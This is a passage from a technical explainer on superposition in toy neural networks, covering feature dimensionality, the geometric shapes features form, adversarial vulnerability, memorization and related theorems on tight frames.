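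Squaring the inner products removes their signs, which is a more serious limitation for correlated features. Two features in one dimension each have D = 1/2 whether their weights are 1/√2 and −1/√2 or both are 1/√2, in which case the network has merged them into one direction. As the two-feature case showed, a common direction works better when the features usually occur together, and opposite directions work better when they rarely do.

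The same problem arises with larger shapes. Reversing one arrow of the triangle leaves every D_i at 2/3, but the reversed feature now has an overlap of +1/2 with each of the other two. When one of those is active alone at 0.8, the reversed feature gets a false reading of 0.4, which the ReLU doesn't remove. Whether interference helps or hurts depends on the signs in the Gram matrix and on which features are active together.

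Shi and colleagues add that D_i doesn't specify a decoder or an accuracy, or show whether the network uses the feature. For the opposite pair with weights 1 and −1, D_i is 1/2 however rare the features are, but the accuracy of the ReLU decoder depends heavily on p. "Half a dimension" can therefore mean almost perfect or rather poor recovery, depending on the decoder and the data.

### Adversarial vulnerability

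An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network's output as wrong as possible. Elhage and colleagues suspected that superposition makes such attacks easier. An attacker can slightly alter each feature that interferes with a target feature, and the effects add up.

If the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, the readout for feature i, before the bias and the ReLU, changes by the inner product of δ with row i of the Gram matrix. For a perturbation of fixed length r, the change is largest when δ points along the row, where it equals r times the row's length. If the feature's direction has length one, the row's squared length is Σ_j (W_i · W_j)² = 1/D_i, so the largest possible squared change is r²/D_i. This is twice as large for a feature in an antipodal pair as for a feature with its own dimension, and 2.5 times as large for a feature in a pentagon.

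Elhage and colleagues tested this with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. They first searched for attacks by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss, but this worked badly for very sparse inputs because the ReLU outputs zero about 99 per cent of the time and the slope there is zero. They then calculated the best attack on each feature from the rows of the Gram matrix and kept the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension, 1/D.

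They were cautious about extending this to real networks, since adversarial examples have good explanations that don't involve superposition. They also trained the toy models on attacked inputs, which reduced superposition, but eliminating it required perturbations 80 per cent as long as the input.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a gradient attack with a little added noise. They trained 30 models with p ranging from 1 down to 0.1. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a marked dip where the features formed antipodal pairs, which the simple formula in terms of 1/D doesn't predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some patterns of interference are easier to exploit than others, even when the amount of superposition is similar.

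Changing p changes the inputs under attack as well as the geometry, so Gorton and Lewis also trained models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs at each value of p. These models were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models trained at the same p. They were often more robust than expected from their reduced superposition, which again suggests that the average number of features per dimension doesn't fully explain vulnerability.

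Nobody knows the true features of ResNet18, a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the network with different degrees of robustness. The activations of the more robust versions were easier to reconstruct at a given sparsity, as expected if those versions had less superposition. This is weaker evidence than the toy models provide, because something else about robust networks might make their activations easier to reconstruct.

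### Storing training examples instead of features

The formula for D_i works for any set of vectors, not just feature directions. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, applied it to the hidden vectors of training examples. If X_i is a training example and h_i = WX_i is its hidden vector, the example's dimensionality is

D_{X_i} = ‖h_i‖² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²

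where ĥ_i is h_i rescaled to length one and the sum runs over all the training examples.

The earlier toy models were trained on new random inputs throughout, but Henighan and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of T examples. Each of the 10,000 features was active with probability p = 0.001, so an example had about ten active features on average. The hidden layer had only two dimensions. The researchers rescaled every example to length one, which makes memorization easier.

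With few examples, the feature directions were scattered irregularly and had low dimensionalities. The hidden vectors of the examples, however, formed a regular polygon with one corner for each of the T examples, and each example had a dimensionality of 2/T, as the tight-frame formula predicts. The network had stored the examples instead of the features, which makes sense when T is much smaller than the number of features, because there are fewer examples to store.

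With thousands of examples, five features formed a pentagon instead, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. At intermediate numbers of examples, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear pattern, and the error on new inputs rose before falling again.

The five pentagon features had dimensionalities noticeably below 2/5. Henighan and colleagues attribute this to the thousands of nearly ignored features, each of which adds a little to the denominator of D_i. If each had a squared projection of 0.0001, together they would raise the denominator from 2.5 to about 3.5, and D_i would fall from 0.4 to about 0.29. A low dimensionality can therefore come from a few large overlaps or from many tiny ones.

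Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the experiment and found the same three regimes, although features became dominant at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Jermyn also varied p and the penalty on large weights. The penalty didn't affect when the change happened, but feature frequency did. Networks began to store features once each one had appeared roughly ten times in the training set. This pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden dimensions.

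Examples and features can also share space. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000, the network stored that example alongside four features, in the position a fifth feature would otherwise have occupied.

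## What shapes do independent features form?

In two dimensions, we can draw feature directions as arrows to see how features share the space. Elhage and colleagues did this for five independent features of decreasing importance. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At p = 0.2 it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, and at p = 0.1 it stored all five as a pentagon. We can't draw arrows in a 30-dimensional space, but each feature's dimensionality D_i measures its share of a dimension, and these values provide strong clues about the shapes.

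### Four hundred features in thirty dimensions

In their main experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 400 independent features, all equally important and equally sparse, and 30 hidden dimensions. They trained networks at many levels of sparsity and plotted D*, the average number of dimensions per stored feature.

D* fell as the features became rarer, but it stayed near 1 over one range of sparsities and near 1/2 over another. Elhage and colleagues note a very vague resemblance to the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which an electrical property of a thin layer of electrons stays at certain fractions as the magnetic field changes. The exact size of the network matters little, because adding features has almost no effect when there are already many more features than dimensions, and doubling the dimensions doubles the number of stored features.

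On the plateau at 1/2, the network stores about 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs. On the plateau at 1, where features are nearly always active, the network behaves like PCA. Because all the features have the same variance, any 30 orthogonal directions in the 400-dimensional input space are equally good, so the network tends to store 30 mixtures of features instead of 30 individual features. If the mixing is even, each feature has a D_i of about 30/400 = 0.075, although D* is 1. Elhage and colleagues believe that the individual scores would also cluster at 1 without this ambiguity.

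For sparser inputs, the individual scores clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, and dropped features scored 0. The researchers identified the shapes by drawing graphs in which a line joined two features if their directions were not orthogonal. Each connected group of features formed one shape. The table gives the overlaps for directions of length one.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D_i | Overlaps of one feature with the others | Features stored if the shape filled 30 dimensions |
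|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | three of −0.33 | 40 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | two of −0.50 | 45 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | one of −1 | 60 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | two of 0.31, two of −0.81 | 75 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | two of 0.33, two of 0.14, one of −0.33, two of −0.80 | 80 |

Even the square antiprism would leave 320 of the 400 features without a direction.

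Antipodal pairs are so common partly because negative overlap between features causes no error when only one feature is active. A space with m dimensions can hold at most 2m directions without a positive overlap between any two, and m orthogonal antipodal pairs reach this limit. A network with 30 dimensions can therefore store up to 60 features with no positive overlap. Storing more than 60 requires some positive overlap, which is worthwhile only if features are rare enough.

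Pentagons have positive interference, since each feature overlaps positively with its two neighbours. Networks limit the resulting errors with negative biases and longer vectors, so the corners lie slightly outside the circle of radius one. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calculates that the best length is about 1.17 and the best bias about −0.28 when inputs have exactly one active feature. With these values, a feature produces a false reading for its neighbours only if its strength is above about 0.67, and the false reading is at most about 0.14. The active feature's own reading is nearly right, at 0.81 for a strength of 0.8.

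A cube has the same D_i as the square antiprism, but each of its corners has a positive overlap of 1/3 with three others. The squares of these overlaps add up to 0.33 for each corner, compared with 0.26 for the antiprism. The antiprism therefore causes smaller errors that the ReLU can't remove.

### The Thomson problem

Several of these shapes also appear as solutions to the much older Thomson problem, which is to find how a given number of electrons would arrange themselves on the surface of a sphere if each repelled all the others. Four electrons form a tetrahedron, and eight form a square antiprism rather than a cube. *Generalized Thomson problem in arbitrary dimensions and non-euclidean geometries* (2013) notes that the solutions include three of the five Platonic solids, the tetrahedron, the octahedron and the icosahedron.

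The connection to the Thomson problem comes from the loss when only one feature is active. Suppose a fixed number of equally important features have unit-length directions, the network has dropped the rest, and all the biases are zero. The feature benefit is then constant, so only the interference depends on how the directions are arranged. The interference equals one third of the sum of (W_i · W_j)² over all ordered pairs of features with a positive overlap. Minimizing this sum means spreading points out on a sphere, as in the Thomson problem.

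The forces are different, however, because electrons repel each other at any distance, whereas two features stop interfering on single-feature inputs once their directions are at least 90 degrees apart. Three electrons confined to a circle always settle 120 degrees apart. Three features in two dimensions can form the same triangle, or an antipodal pair with the third feature at right angles to it. Neither arrangement causes any error when only one feature is active, so the choice between them depends on inputs with two or more active features. With directions of length one and no biases, the expected loss for small p is about 0.375p² for the triangle and 0.333p² for the other arrangement. The triangle is slightly worse in this case, though training can also adjust the lengths and biases.

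The network also determines how many points there are, since it can drop features, while the Thomson problem fixes the number in advance. The network's sphere is also in 30 dimensions rather than three. For repelling particles in four dimensions, *Generalized Thomson problem in arbitrary dimensions and non-euclidean geometries* reports solutions that include the five-cornered analogue of a tetrahedron. Features arranged like this would have a dimensionality of 4/5, which is not one of the fractions that Elhage and colleagues list. All the shapes they list fit into three dimensions or fewer.

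### Why large arrangements split into small shapes

Elhage and colleagues suggest that a large arrangement often consists of small shapes in orthogonal subspaces. Some Thomson solutions in three dimensions have this structure. For example, five electrons form a triangular bipyramid, with three corners in a triangle around the equator and the other two at the poles. The poles are an antipodal pair on a line perpendicular to the triangle's plane, so the features at the poles don't interfere with those in the triangle.

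In the trained networks, the three features in the triangle of a triangular bipyramid had a dimensionality of 2/3 each, and the two at the poles had 1/2 each. If all five had shared the three dimensions equally, each would have had 3/5. Similarly, a pentagonal bipyramid has five features with 2/5 each and two with 1/2 each, rather than seven with 3/7 each. An octahedron consists of three antipodal pairs, so its features all have 1/2. Mathematicians call this way of combining shapes in orthogonal subspaces a tegum product.

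Splitting the space reduces the number of features that can interfere with any one feature. For example, a model can store 60 features in 30 dimensions as antipodal pairs, where each feature overlaps with one other and the squared overlap is 1. The features could also form a single tight frame in which each overlaps with all 59 others. The squared overlaps would still add up to 1, so D_i is 1/2 in both cases, but the typical overlap in the tight frame is only about 0.13 in size.

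With p = 0.05, an active feature in an antipodal pair has interference only 5 per cent of the time, when its partner is also active. In the evenly spread arrangement, at least one of the 59 features that overlap with it is active about 95 per cent of the time. Some of these overlaps must also be positive, so a single active feature causes false readings for others. Without the ReLU, pairs would have no advantage, because only the sum of the squared overlaps would matter.

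Features do not always divide cleanly into these subspaces. Ivanov and colleagues measured how much of each feature's squared length lay in one subspace, across their 3,200 trained networks. Less sparse features each lay almost entirely in one subspace. At high sparsity, some features spread across several, but these used only a small part of the total capacity. Interference adds less to the loss when features are rare, which reduces the pressure to keep the groups separate.

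### When one feature differs from the rest

Real features are unlikely to be equally frequent. To see how unequal frequency affects the shapes, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features in two dimensions, keeping four features at p = 0.05 and varying the frequency of the fifth.

When all five features were equally frequent, they formed a regular pentagon. Making the fifth feature more frequent stretched the pentagon, as the other features moved away from it. Making it rarer brought its neighbours closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, at p = 0.02, the best arrangement changed abruptly. The four common features formed two antipodal pairs at right angles, and the network no longer represented the fifth.

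The formulas for two features in one dimension help explain the change. When all five features have p = 0.05, the formulas give a loss of about 0.018 for two pairs and a dropped feature, and almost all of that loss comes from the dropped feature. If the dropped feature has p = 0.02 instead, the loss falls to about 0.008. The pentagon's loss falls more slowly because much of it comes from interference among the other four features, so the two loss curves eventually cross.

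Gradient descent often failed to move from one arrangement to the other, so many training runs ended in the one with higher loss. Because runs ended in both arrangements, Elhage and colleagues could plot a separate loss curve for each shape. The curves crossed, which confirmed a first-order phase change, like the jump between an antipodal pair and a dropped feature in the smallest case.

A similar effect of frequency appears in much larger networks. Guo and colleagues gave 10,000 features unequal frequencies and calculated how the best arrangement would change. More frequent features receive a larger share of a dimension and suffer less interference, so they need shorter vectors and biases that are less negative. The vector lengths in the trained networks changed in the predicted direction.

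### Jumps during training

Features can also jump between fractions during training. Elhage and colleagues followed a network with many equal features, all of which ended up in antipodal pairs, with a dimensionality of 1/2. Along the way, some features jumped suddenly from one dimensionality to another and swapped places with other features, rather than drifting gradually. The loss dropped at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. The researchers compared the jumps to those between energy levels in an atom, and suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks hide many small jumps of this kind.

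In the comments published with the paper, McGrath proposed an explanation for the jumps, based on the exact two-feature solution. The loss in that solution can have more than one local minimum. If larger networks also have several minima, the jumps could be moves between them.

Chen and colleagues studied the jumps in a smaller network, with six features in two dimensions and exactly one feature active at a time. They started some runs near a square, which is two antipodal pairs, so that training would pass through several arrangements. The loss stayed level for long periods and then fell suddenly, and the levels matched the losses they had calculated for particular shapes. In a typical sequence, the network went from a square to a pentagon, and then learned to output the dropped sixth feature's mean value of 1/12 instead of zero. That last step reduced the loss from 0.069 to 0.062.

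The network could have reached a lower loss, 0.048, with a hexagon. The pentagon stores its five features more accurately, but when the network outputs zero for the missing sixth feature, that feature adds about 0.056 to the loss, more than the hexagon's total. Chen and colleagues never saw training move from a pentagon to a hexagon. They suggest that the two arrangements may be too far apart, or that a barrier of higher loss may separate them. Instead of using gradient descent, they also drew weights at random, favouring those that fitted a set of training examples. Hexagons became more common than pentagons once the set contained between 600 and 700 examples.

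Chen and colleagues' result complicates a remark by Elhage and colleagues that their networks do not arrange six independent features as a hexagon. Even if trained networks don't form a shape, its loss isn't necessarily higher. However, Chen and colleagues' inputs never contained two active features at once. Independent features are sometimes active together, so the hexagon's advantage applies to them only if they are active rarely enough.

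### How robust are the shapes?

Other researchers have reproduced the shapes several times. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reported that they had easily reproduced similar plots of the individual dimensionalities and the jumps during training. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organization, replicated the plot of dimensions per feature. Spencer Becker-Kahn, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, obtained consistent results with very small networks. In 2024, an independent programmer published code that replicates every plot in the paper.

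The shapes also appear in work with other aims. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used the toy model to test a method for breaking a network's weights into parts, and notes that the feature directions form regular polygons for certain network sizes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained a new toy model and found pairs of features with nearly opposite directions, with cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999 (−1 is exactly opposite). It also trained sparse autoencoders on the model. A single learned direction could match both features of a pair almost perfectly, but it became active for only one of them, because the autoencoder responds only to positive values along each direction. A search based on directions alone would therefore count both features as recovered, even though the autoencoder detects only one.

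These replications make it very unlikely that a programming error explains the shapes, but they use essentially the same model. Clean shapes also depend on the training conditions. In a later note, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of the paper's authors, reported that the structure often became cleaner when more features competed for the same dimensions, especially at high sparsity. Longer training also seemed to help. They described this as a brief investigation that needed more work.

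Two-dimensional networks are easy to draw, but Elhage and colleagues found them much harder to optimize than three-dimensional ones. They had to train each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. One likely reason is that a direction on a circle can't move past its neighbour without pointing the same way or shrinking to nearly zero, whereas in three dimensions it can go around. The neat pentagons in published figures are therefore the best of several attempts, and a single training run doesn't reliably produce them.

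Elhage and colleagues wrote that the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and was quite likely at least partly peculiar to their model. Later work supports their caution. Shi and colleagues note that the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, which has a different objective, favours one large group of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU model splits them into small shapes. So sharing dimensions does not by itself produce pentagons and tetrahedra.

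The shapes may also depend on scale. Guo and colleagues associate the regular shapes with small numbers of active features and hidden dimensions. For their networks with 10,000 features, they treated the interference on each stored feature as random noise from many small overlaps, and assumed an average squared overlap close to 1/m, the value for random directions. This approximation predicted the networks' losses well without reference to polygons or polyhedra. It ignores the detailed arrangement of the directions, so small regular groups could still exist in such networks, but they aren't needed to explain the overall loss.

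## How much of this geometry can be derived mathematically?

Guo and colleagues assumed that the average squared overlap in their 10,000-feature networks was 1/m, the value for random directions. With many more features than dimensions, this is almost the smallest average possible. The bound that shows this is the simplest mathematical result about superposition. Other results show how much of a dimension each feature should get, which polygons training can settle near, and what any arrangement that uses all the capacity must look like. None of them derives the shapes in the 400-feature experiment from the loss alone.

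### The smallest possible total overlap

If n feature directions have length one in m dimensions, with n at least m, then

Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)² ≥ n(n − m)/m.

The proof uses the m-by-m matrix WWᵀ instead of the n-by-n Gram matrix WᵀW. Its m eigenvalues are the total squared projections of the features onto m mutually orthogonal directions, so they add up to n, the sum of the squared lengths. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of (W_i · W_j)² over all i and j, including i = j. Because the eigenvalues have a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal n/m, which gives n²/m. Subtracting the n terms with i = j leaves a minimum of n(n − m)/m.

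Equal eigenvalues mean that the squared projections add up to the same number in every direction, so tight frames are exactly the arrangements that reach the bound. For a pentagon the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. The pentagon reaches it because each corner's squared overlaps with the other four add up to 1.5.

Dividing the bound by the number of ordered pairs, n(n − 1), gives the smallest possible average squared overlap, (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). For 60 features in 30 dimensions this is 0.017, about half the average of 0.033 for random directions. For 400 features in 30 dimensions it is 0.031, so random directions are nearly as good as the best arrangement. Minimizing the total overlap therefore does little to favor regular shapes when features far outnumber dimensions.

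The largest overlap can't be smaller than the square root of this average. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* calls this limit the Welch–Rankin bound. Only tight frames whose overlaps are all the same size, such as the triangle and the tetrahedron, reach it. For five directions in a plane, the bound is 0.61, but the largest overlap in a pentagon is 0.81.

### How much of a dimension should each feature get?

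Scherlis and colleagues answered this question exactly for a network that computes a sum of squares. The target is y = Σ v_i x_i², where the coefficient v_i serves as the importance of feature i. The network calculates h = Wx, squares each of the m hidden values, adds up the squares and adds a bias b. Multiplying out the squares gives

output = Σ_i ‖W_i‖² x_i² + Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j) x_i x_j + b.

The first sum matches the target if ‖W_i‖² = v_i. The second sum is interference, because the target contains no products of different features. If the features are independent, with the same distribution, mean zero and variance one, and b has its best value, the expected squared error is

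L = (κ − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)².

Here κ is the kurtosis, the mean of x_i⁴. It is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. For a feature that is active with probability p and then uniform between −a and a, κ = 1.8/p, so κ = 9 corresponds to p = 0.2 and κ = 3 to p = 0.6. Rarer features increase the weight of the first sum, so more overlap is tolerable when it improves the values of ‖W_i‖².

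The squared inner products of W_i with all the feature vectors, including itself, add up to ‖W_i‖⁴/D_i by the definition of D_i. The loss therefore depends only on the feature vectors' lengths and dimensionalities. Increasing D_i lowers the loss at a rate of 2(‖W_i‖²/D_i)², which is the marginal value of capacity for feature i.

In the best allocation, all features with a fractional share have the same marginal value. Otherwise, moving a little capacity from a feature with a lower marginal value to one with a higher marginal value would reduce the loss. A feature with a whole dimension can have a higher marginal value, since its share can't grow, and a dropped feature can have a lower one. This argument applies to any model in which extra capacity never increases the loss and some weight matrix achieves each allocation.

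Choosing the best length for a given share gives

‖W_i‖²/D_i = (κ − 1)v_i / ((κ − 3)D_i + 2).

If κ is above 3, this ratio falls as D_i grows, and these diminishing returns make sharing worthwhile. If κ is below 3, the ratio rises, and each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. At κ = 3, the ratio doesn't depend on D_i. With every v_i equal to 1, the loss at κ = 3 is exactly twice that of the linear network discussed earlier, in which sharing a dimension and dropping a feature could give the same loss.

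Suppose six equally important features share three dimensions equally, with v_i = 1 and κ = 9. Each feature gets half a dimension and a squared length of 0.8, and the total loss is 9.6. Storing three features perfectly and dropping the other three gives a loss of 24. At κ = 3, both options give a loss of 6. If the features are always active, so that κ = 1.8, dropping three is better, with a loss of 2.4 compared with 3.4 for sharing.

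When one feature's coefficient differs from the others, each feature's fractional share is (8v_i/c − 2)/6, where v_i is its coefficient and c is the common value of ‖W_i‖²/D_i at κ = 9. The six shares must add up to 3, which determines c. If one coefficient is 1.5 and the other five are 1, c = 1.73.

| Coefficient of the first feature (the others have 1) | Share of the first feature | Share of each other feature |
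|---|---|---|
| 0.36 or less | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 1.82 or more | 1 | 0.40 |

The range in which the feature shares dimensions depends on κ. At κ = 3, the range shrinks to a single point, and the feature goes from having no dimension to having a whole one as its coefficient passes 1. As κ increases, the lower limit of the range approaches 0 and the upper limit approaches 2.5. A feature 2.5 times as important as the others therefore always gets its own dimension in this example.

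That threshold does not hold in the reconstruction model of Elhage and colleagues. When Scherlis and colleagues trained that model with six features in three dimensions, features shared dimensions even when they were orders of magnitude more important than the rest. They also replaced the squares in their own model with ReLU or GELU, a smoother variant. The basic pattern remained, with a sharp switch when features were common and a gradual change when they were rare.

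### Why does the quadratic model form one large block?

If the dimensionalities of the features add up to m, the features must form mutually orthogonal tight frames, which Scherlis and colleagues call "blocks". Their proof uses only linear algebra and makes no assumptions about the features or the loss.

The theorem requires every feature in a block to have the same ratio of squared length to dimensionality. It also requires the dimensionalities in a block to add up to a whole number, the number of dimensions the block spans. If a feature's vector becomes longer while the block remains a tight frame, the feature's dimensionality rises and its vector turns away from the others. When its dimensionality reaches 1, the feature is orthogonal to the rest and forms its own block.

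In the quadratic model, the best allocation gives all the sharing features the same ratio, c. A single tight frame provides this, and Scherlis and colleagues proved that one exists for any list of shares between 0 and 1 that adds up to m. In the example with one coefficient of 1.5, one feature has a share of 0.82 and the other five have 0.44 each. No subset of these shares adds up to 1 or 2, so the six features can't split into smaller blocks.

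Six equal features could split into three antipodal pairs, which would also have the lowest possible loss of 9.6. Many less regular tight frames have the same loss, because the loss doesn't depend on which features overlap, so minimizing it doesn't favor pairs. In the model's trained networks, the features formed one large block, except for those that were dropped or had a whole dimension to themselves.

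The ReLU model does tend to form small blocks. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that setting the lengths in each block separately helps the model, although they don't derive this from its loss. Another reason is that interference is less likely in small groups, as discussed earlier.

Block size also matters for interpreting a network. If the blocks are small, we can rotate the hidden space so that each coordinate mixes only a few features, whereas the coordinates of one large block mix many features under any rotation.

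### Which polygons can training settle near?

The quadratic model explains allocation but not polygons. For polygons, we can return to the ReLU model and use the inputs Chen and colleagues studied, which always have exactly one active feature. Because every feature is equally likely to be the active one, they could calculate the loss exactly for any weights and biases.

The calculation of false readings shows how this works. Suppose feature i is active at strength x and overlaps with feature j by g, where g is positive. If b_j is negative, the output for feature j is zero until gx exceeds −b_j, and gx + b_j after that. Integrating the squared output over strengths from 0 to 1 gives

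(g + b_j)³ / (3g)

if g is greater than −b_j, and zero otherwise. The error on the active feature has a similar formula. Adding all these terms and dividing by the number of features gives the loss.

For six features in two dimensions, this gives 0.06874 for the best pentagon and 0.04819 for the best hexagon. Each feature in the hexagon contributes 0.0080, about three times the 0.0026 from each feature stored in the pentagon, so the pentagon's total is higher only because of the feature it leaves out.

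Chen and colleagues then looked for critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. Gradient descent slows down near a critical point, even one that isn't a minimum, and this produces a plateau in the loss. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points if the vectors and biases have particular values and the network drops the remaining features. For more than eight features, they conjecture that a polygon with one corner per feature is a critical point only if the number of features is a multiple of four.

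Polygons with the same number of corners can have different biases. A dropped feature can output zero or its mean, and a corner of the square can have such a negative bias that its output is always zero. For six features in two dimensions, these choices give 18 known families of critical points. There may be others, since the classification is only partial. The formula gives these losses for the sequence of stages that ends in a pentagon, and for the hexagon:

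| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| Square with one output always zero, and both dropped features at their mean | 0.153 |
| Square, with one dropped feature at its mean and the other at zero | 0.104 |
| Pentagon, with the dropped feature at zero | 0.069 |
| Pentagon, with the dropped feature at its mean | 0.062 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 |

Training passed through the first four in this order, though not every run went through the whole sequence. The exact losses don't show which transitions gradient descent will make, or why it never reached the hexagon.

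The theory also explains why hexagons overtook pentagons at between 600 and 700 training examples when Chen and colleagues sampled weights at random. Such sampling favours arrangements with a low value of

TL + λ ln T + constant,

where T is the number of examples, L is the loss and λ measures how precisely an arrangement fixes the weights. In a pentagon, the missing feature's two weights and one bias can vary within limits without changing the loss. A hexagon fixes all three, and each adds 1/2 to λ, which rises from 7 to 8.5. The constant also favours the pentagon, by about 2.75, because the sampling prefers small weights. The hexagon's lower loss outweighs these disadvantages when 0.02055T exceeds 1.5 ln T + 2.75, which happens at about 601 examples.

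Having exactly one active feature is the limiting case of rare independent features if we ignore inputs with no active features. Those empty inputs make no difference when all the biases are zero or negative, as in the hexagon and the first pentagon. They matter when the model drops a feature and outputs its mean instead. That mean is 1/12 when exactly one of six features is active, but p/2 when features are rare and independent, so a bias of 1/12 would then cause an error on almost every input. The polygons are therefore more likely to carry over to independent features than the stages with positive biases.

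### What does full use of capacity imply?

The theory of Ivanov and colleagues extends beyond two dimensions. It assumes that the dimensionalities add up to m, which they call capacity saturation, and studies the eigenspaces of WWᵀ. An eigenspace is a set of directions that a matrix rescales by the same factor, its eigenvalue. Groups of features are easier to find from these eigenspaces than from the Gram matrix, because reordering the features rearranges the Gram matrix but leaves WWᵀ unchanged.

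In the earlier example of a triangle and an antipodal pair in three dimensions, with all five vectors of length one, WWᵀ multiplies vectors in the triangle's plane by 3/2 and vectors on the pair's axis by 2. The dimensionality of each feature is the reciprocal of its group's multiplier, which is 2/3 for the triangle and 1/2 for the pair.

A feature can also have parts in several eigenspaces. Its dimensionality is then

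D_i = ‖W_i‖² / (average eigenvalue),

where each eigenvalue counts in proportion to how much of the feature's squared length lies in its eigenspace. The leverage score, the upper limit on D_i discussed earlier, is ‖W_i‖² times the average of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues. The average of the reciprocals is always greater than the reciprocal of the average, unless only one eigenvalue is involved. For a feature of length one split equally between eigenvalues of 3/2 and 2, D_i is 0.571 and the leverage score is 0.583. A feature that spans two eigenspaces therefore wastes some capacity.

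This leads to the block theorem again, with one tight frame in each eigenspace if the network wastes no capacity. The proof doesn't show that training will use all the capacity, but the 3,200 trained networks used nearly all of it. Ivanov and colleagues also analyse why these arrangements might persist under gradient descent, but present their stability as a hypothesis.

The theorem also leaves much of the geometry undetermined. For example, thirty antipodal pairs of unit vectors in 30 dimensions all have the eigenvalue 2, so WWᵀ is twice the identity matrix. The theorem then shows only that the 60 features form a single tight frame, which doesn't distinguish the pairs from one large irregular block.

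Dimensionality doesn't determine the shape either. Suppose eight feature directions of length one point to the corners of a cube. The four directions in the top face form a tight frame in three dimensions, meaning that their squared projections add up to 4/3 in every direction, and so do the four in the bottom face. We can therefore rotate the top face by any angle without changing WWᵀ, which remains 8/3 times the identity, or any feature's D_i, which remains 3/8. Rotating it by 45 degrees turns the cube into a square antiprism. Only the overlaps between pairs of features change, and these give the antiprism its advantage in the ReLU model.

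Shapes with one more feature than dimensions are an exception. If m + 1 feature vectors of equal length form a tight frame in m dimensions, they must form a triangle, a tetrahedron or their higher-dimensional equivalent, except that some vectors may be reversed. Requiring the vectors to add up to zero rules out the reversed versions. For other shapes, Ivanov and colleagues compare the eigenspaces of the Gram matrix with those of known symmetric patterns. This can identify the shape a network has formed, but it doesn't explain why that shape formed.

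### How many features can be active at once?

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (August 2026) studies when a given set of directions allows a network to tell which features are active. It uses the same ReLU model, but every feature is either 0 or 1. The output only has to be positive for active features and zero for inactive ones, so small errors in strength don't matter.

The first result covers any combination of up to k active features. A suitable bias exists if and only if, for every feature i, the sum of its k largest positive overlaps and the sizes of its k − 1 most negative overlaps is less than ‖W_i‖². The positive overlaps determine how negative the bias must be to prevent false readings. When feature i is active, k − 1 other active features can lower its reading by at most the total size of those negative overlaps.

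This test is easy to apply to the shapes in the toy models. When the directions again have length one, the total must be less than 1.

| Shape | Total for k = 2 | Most features that can be active in any combination |
|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Triangle | 0 + 0.50 = 0.50 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 0 + 0.33 = 0.33 | 3 |
| Pentagon | 0.62 + 0.81 = 1.43 | 1 |
| Square antiprism | 0.67 + 0.80 = 1.47 | 1 |

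By this standard, three features in two dimensions should form a triangle. The alternative is an antipodal pair and a separate feature, but this arrangement fails when both members of the pair are active. Under squared error, with unit lengths and no biases, the triangle was slightly worse than the alternative. The best geometry therefore depends on whether the network must recover the exact strengths of the features or only identify which ones are active.

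For larger sets of features, the paper studies equiangular tight frames, whose overlaps all have the smallest size the Welch–Rankin bound allows. With more than m + 1 features, such a frame can handle any combination of roughly √m/2 active features or slightly more. Random directions also work with high probability for up to √(m/ln n) active features, ignoring constant factors.

The limit is higher if features are active independently at random and the network only has to succeed on most inputs. In the worst case, all the overlaps push a readout in the same direction, but with random inputs they partly cancel. The paper sets each bias so that the threshold lies halfway between the expected readings for an absent and a present feature. For a tight frame of unit vectors with a largest overlap of μ, it proves that the network identifies all the active features with probability at least 1 − ε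 if

p ≤ (m/n) × (1/(8 ln(2n/ε)) − μ/6).

With small enough overlaps, this allows a number of active features proportional to m/ln n, which eventually grows much faster than √m. However, the constants are conservative. Suppose there are ten features per dimension, all overlaps are as small as possible and ε is 0.01. With 1,000 dimensions, the formula guarantees success for an average of only 3.6 active features, while the worst-case result allows any 17. With a million dimensions, the formula allows an average of about 5,700, and the worst-case result allows any 527.

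These theorems show that tight frames with small overlaps are good arrangements and that the small negative biases of trained toy models are a sensible way to use them, but not that training produces such arrangements.

### Which results assume independent features?

| Result | Assumption about the features | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on total overlap | None | Directions of length one |
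| Capacity allocation in the quadratic model | Independent, with identical distributions | Mean zero, variance one |
| Block theorem and spectral theory | None | Dimensionalities add up to m |
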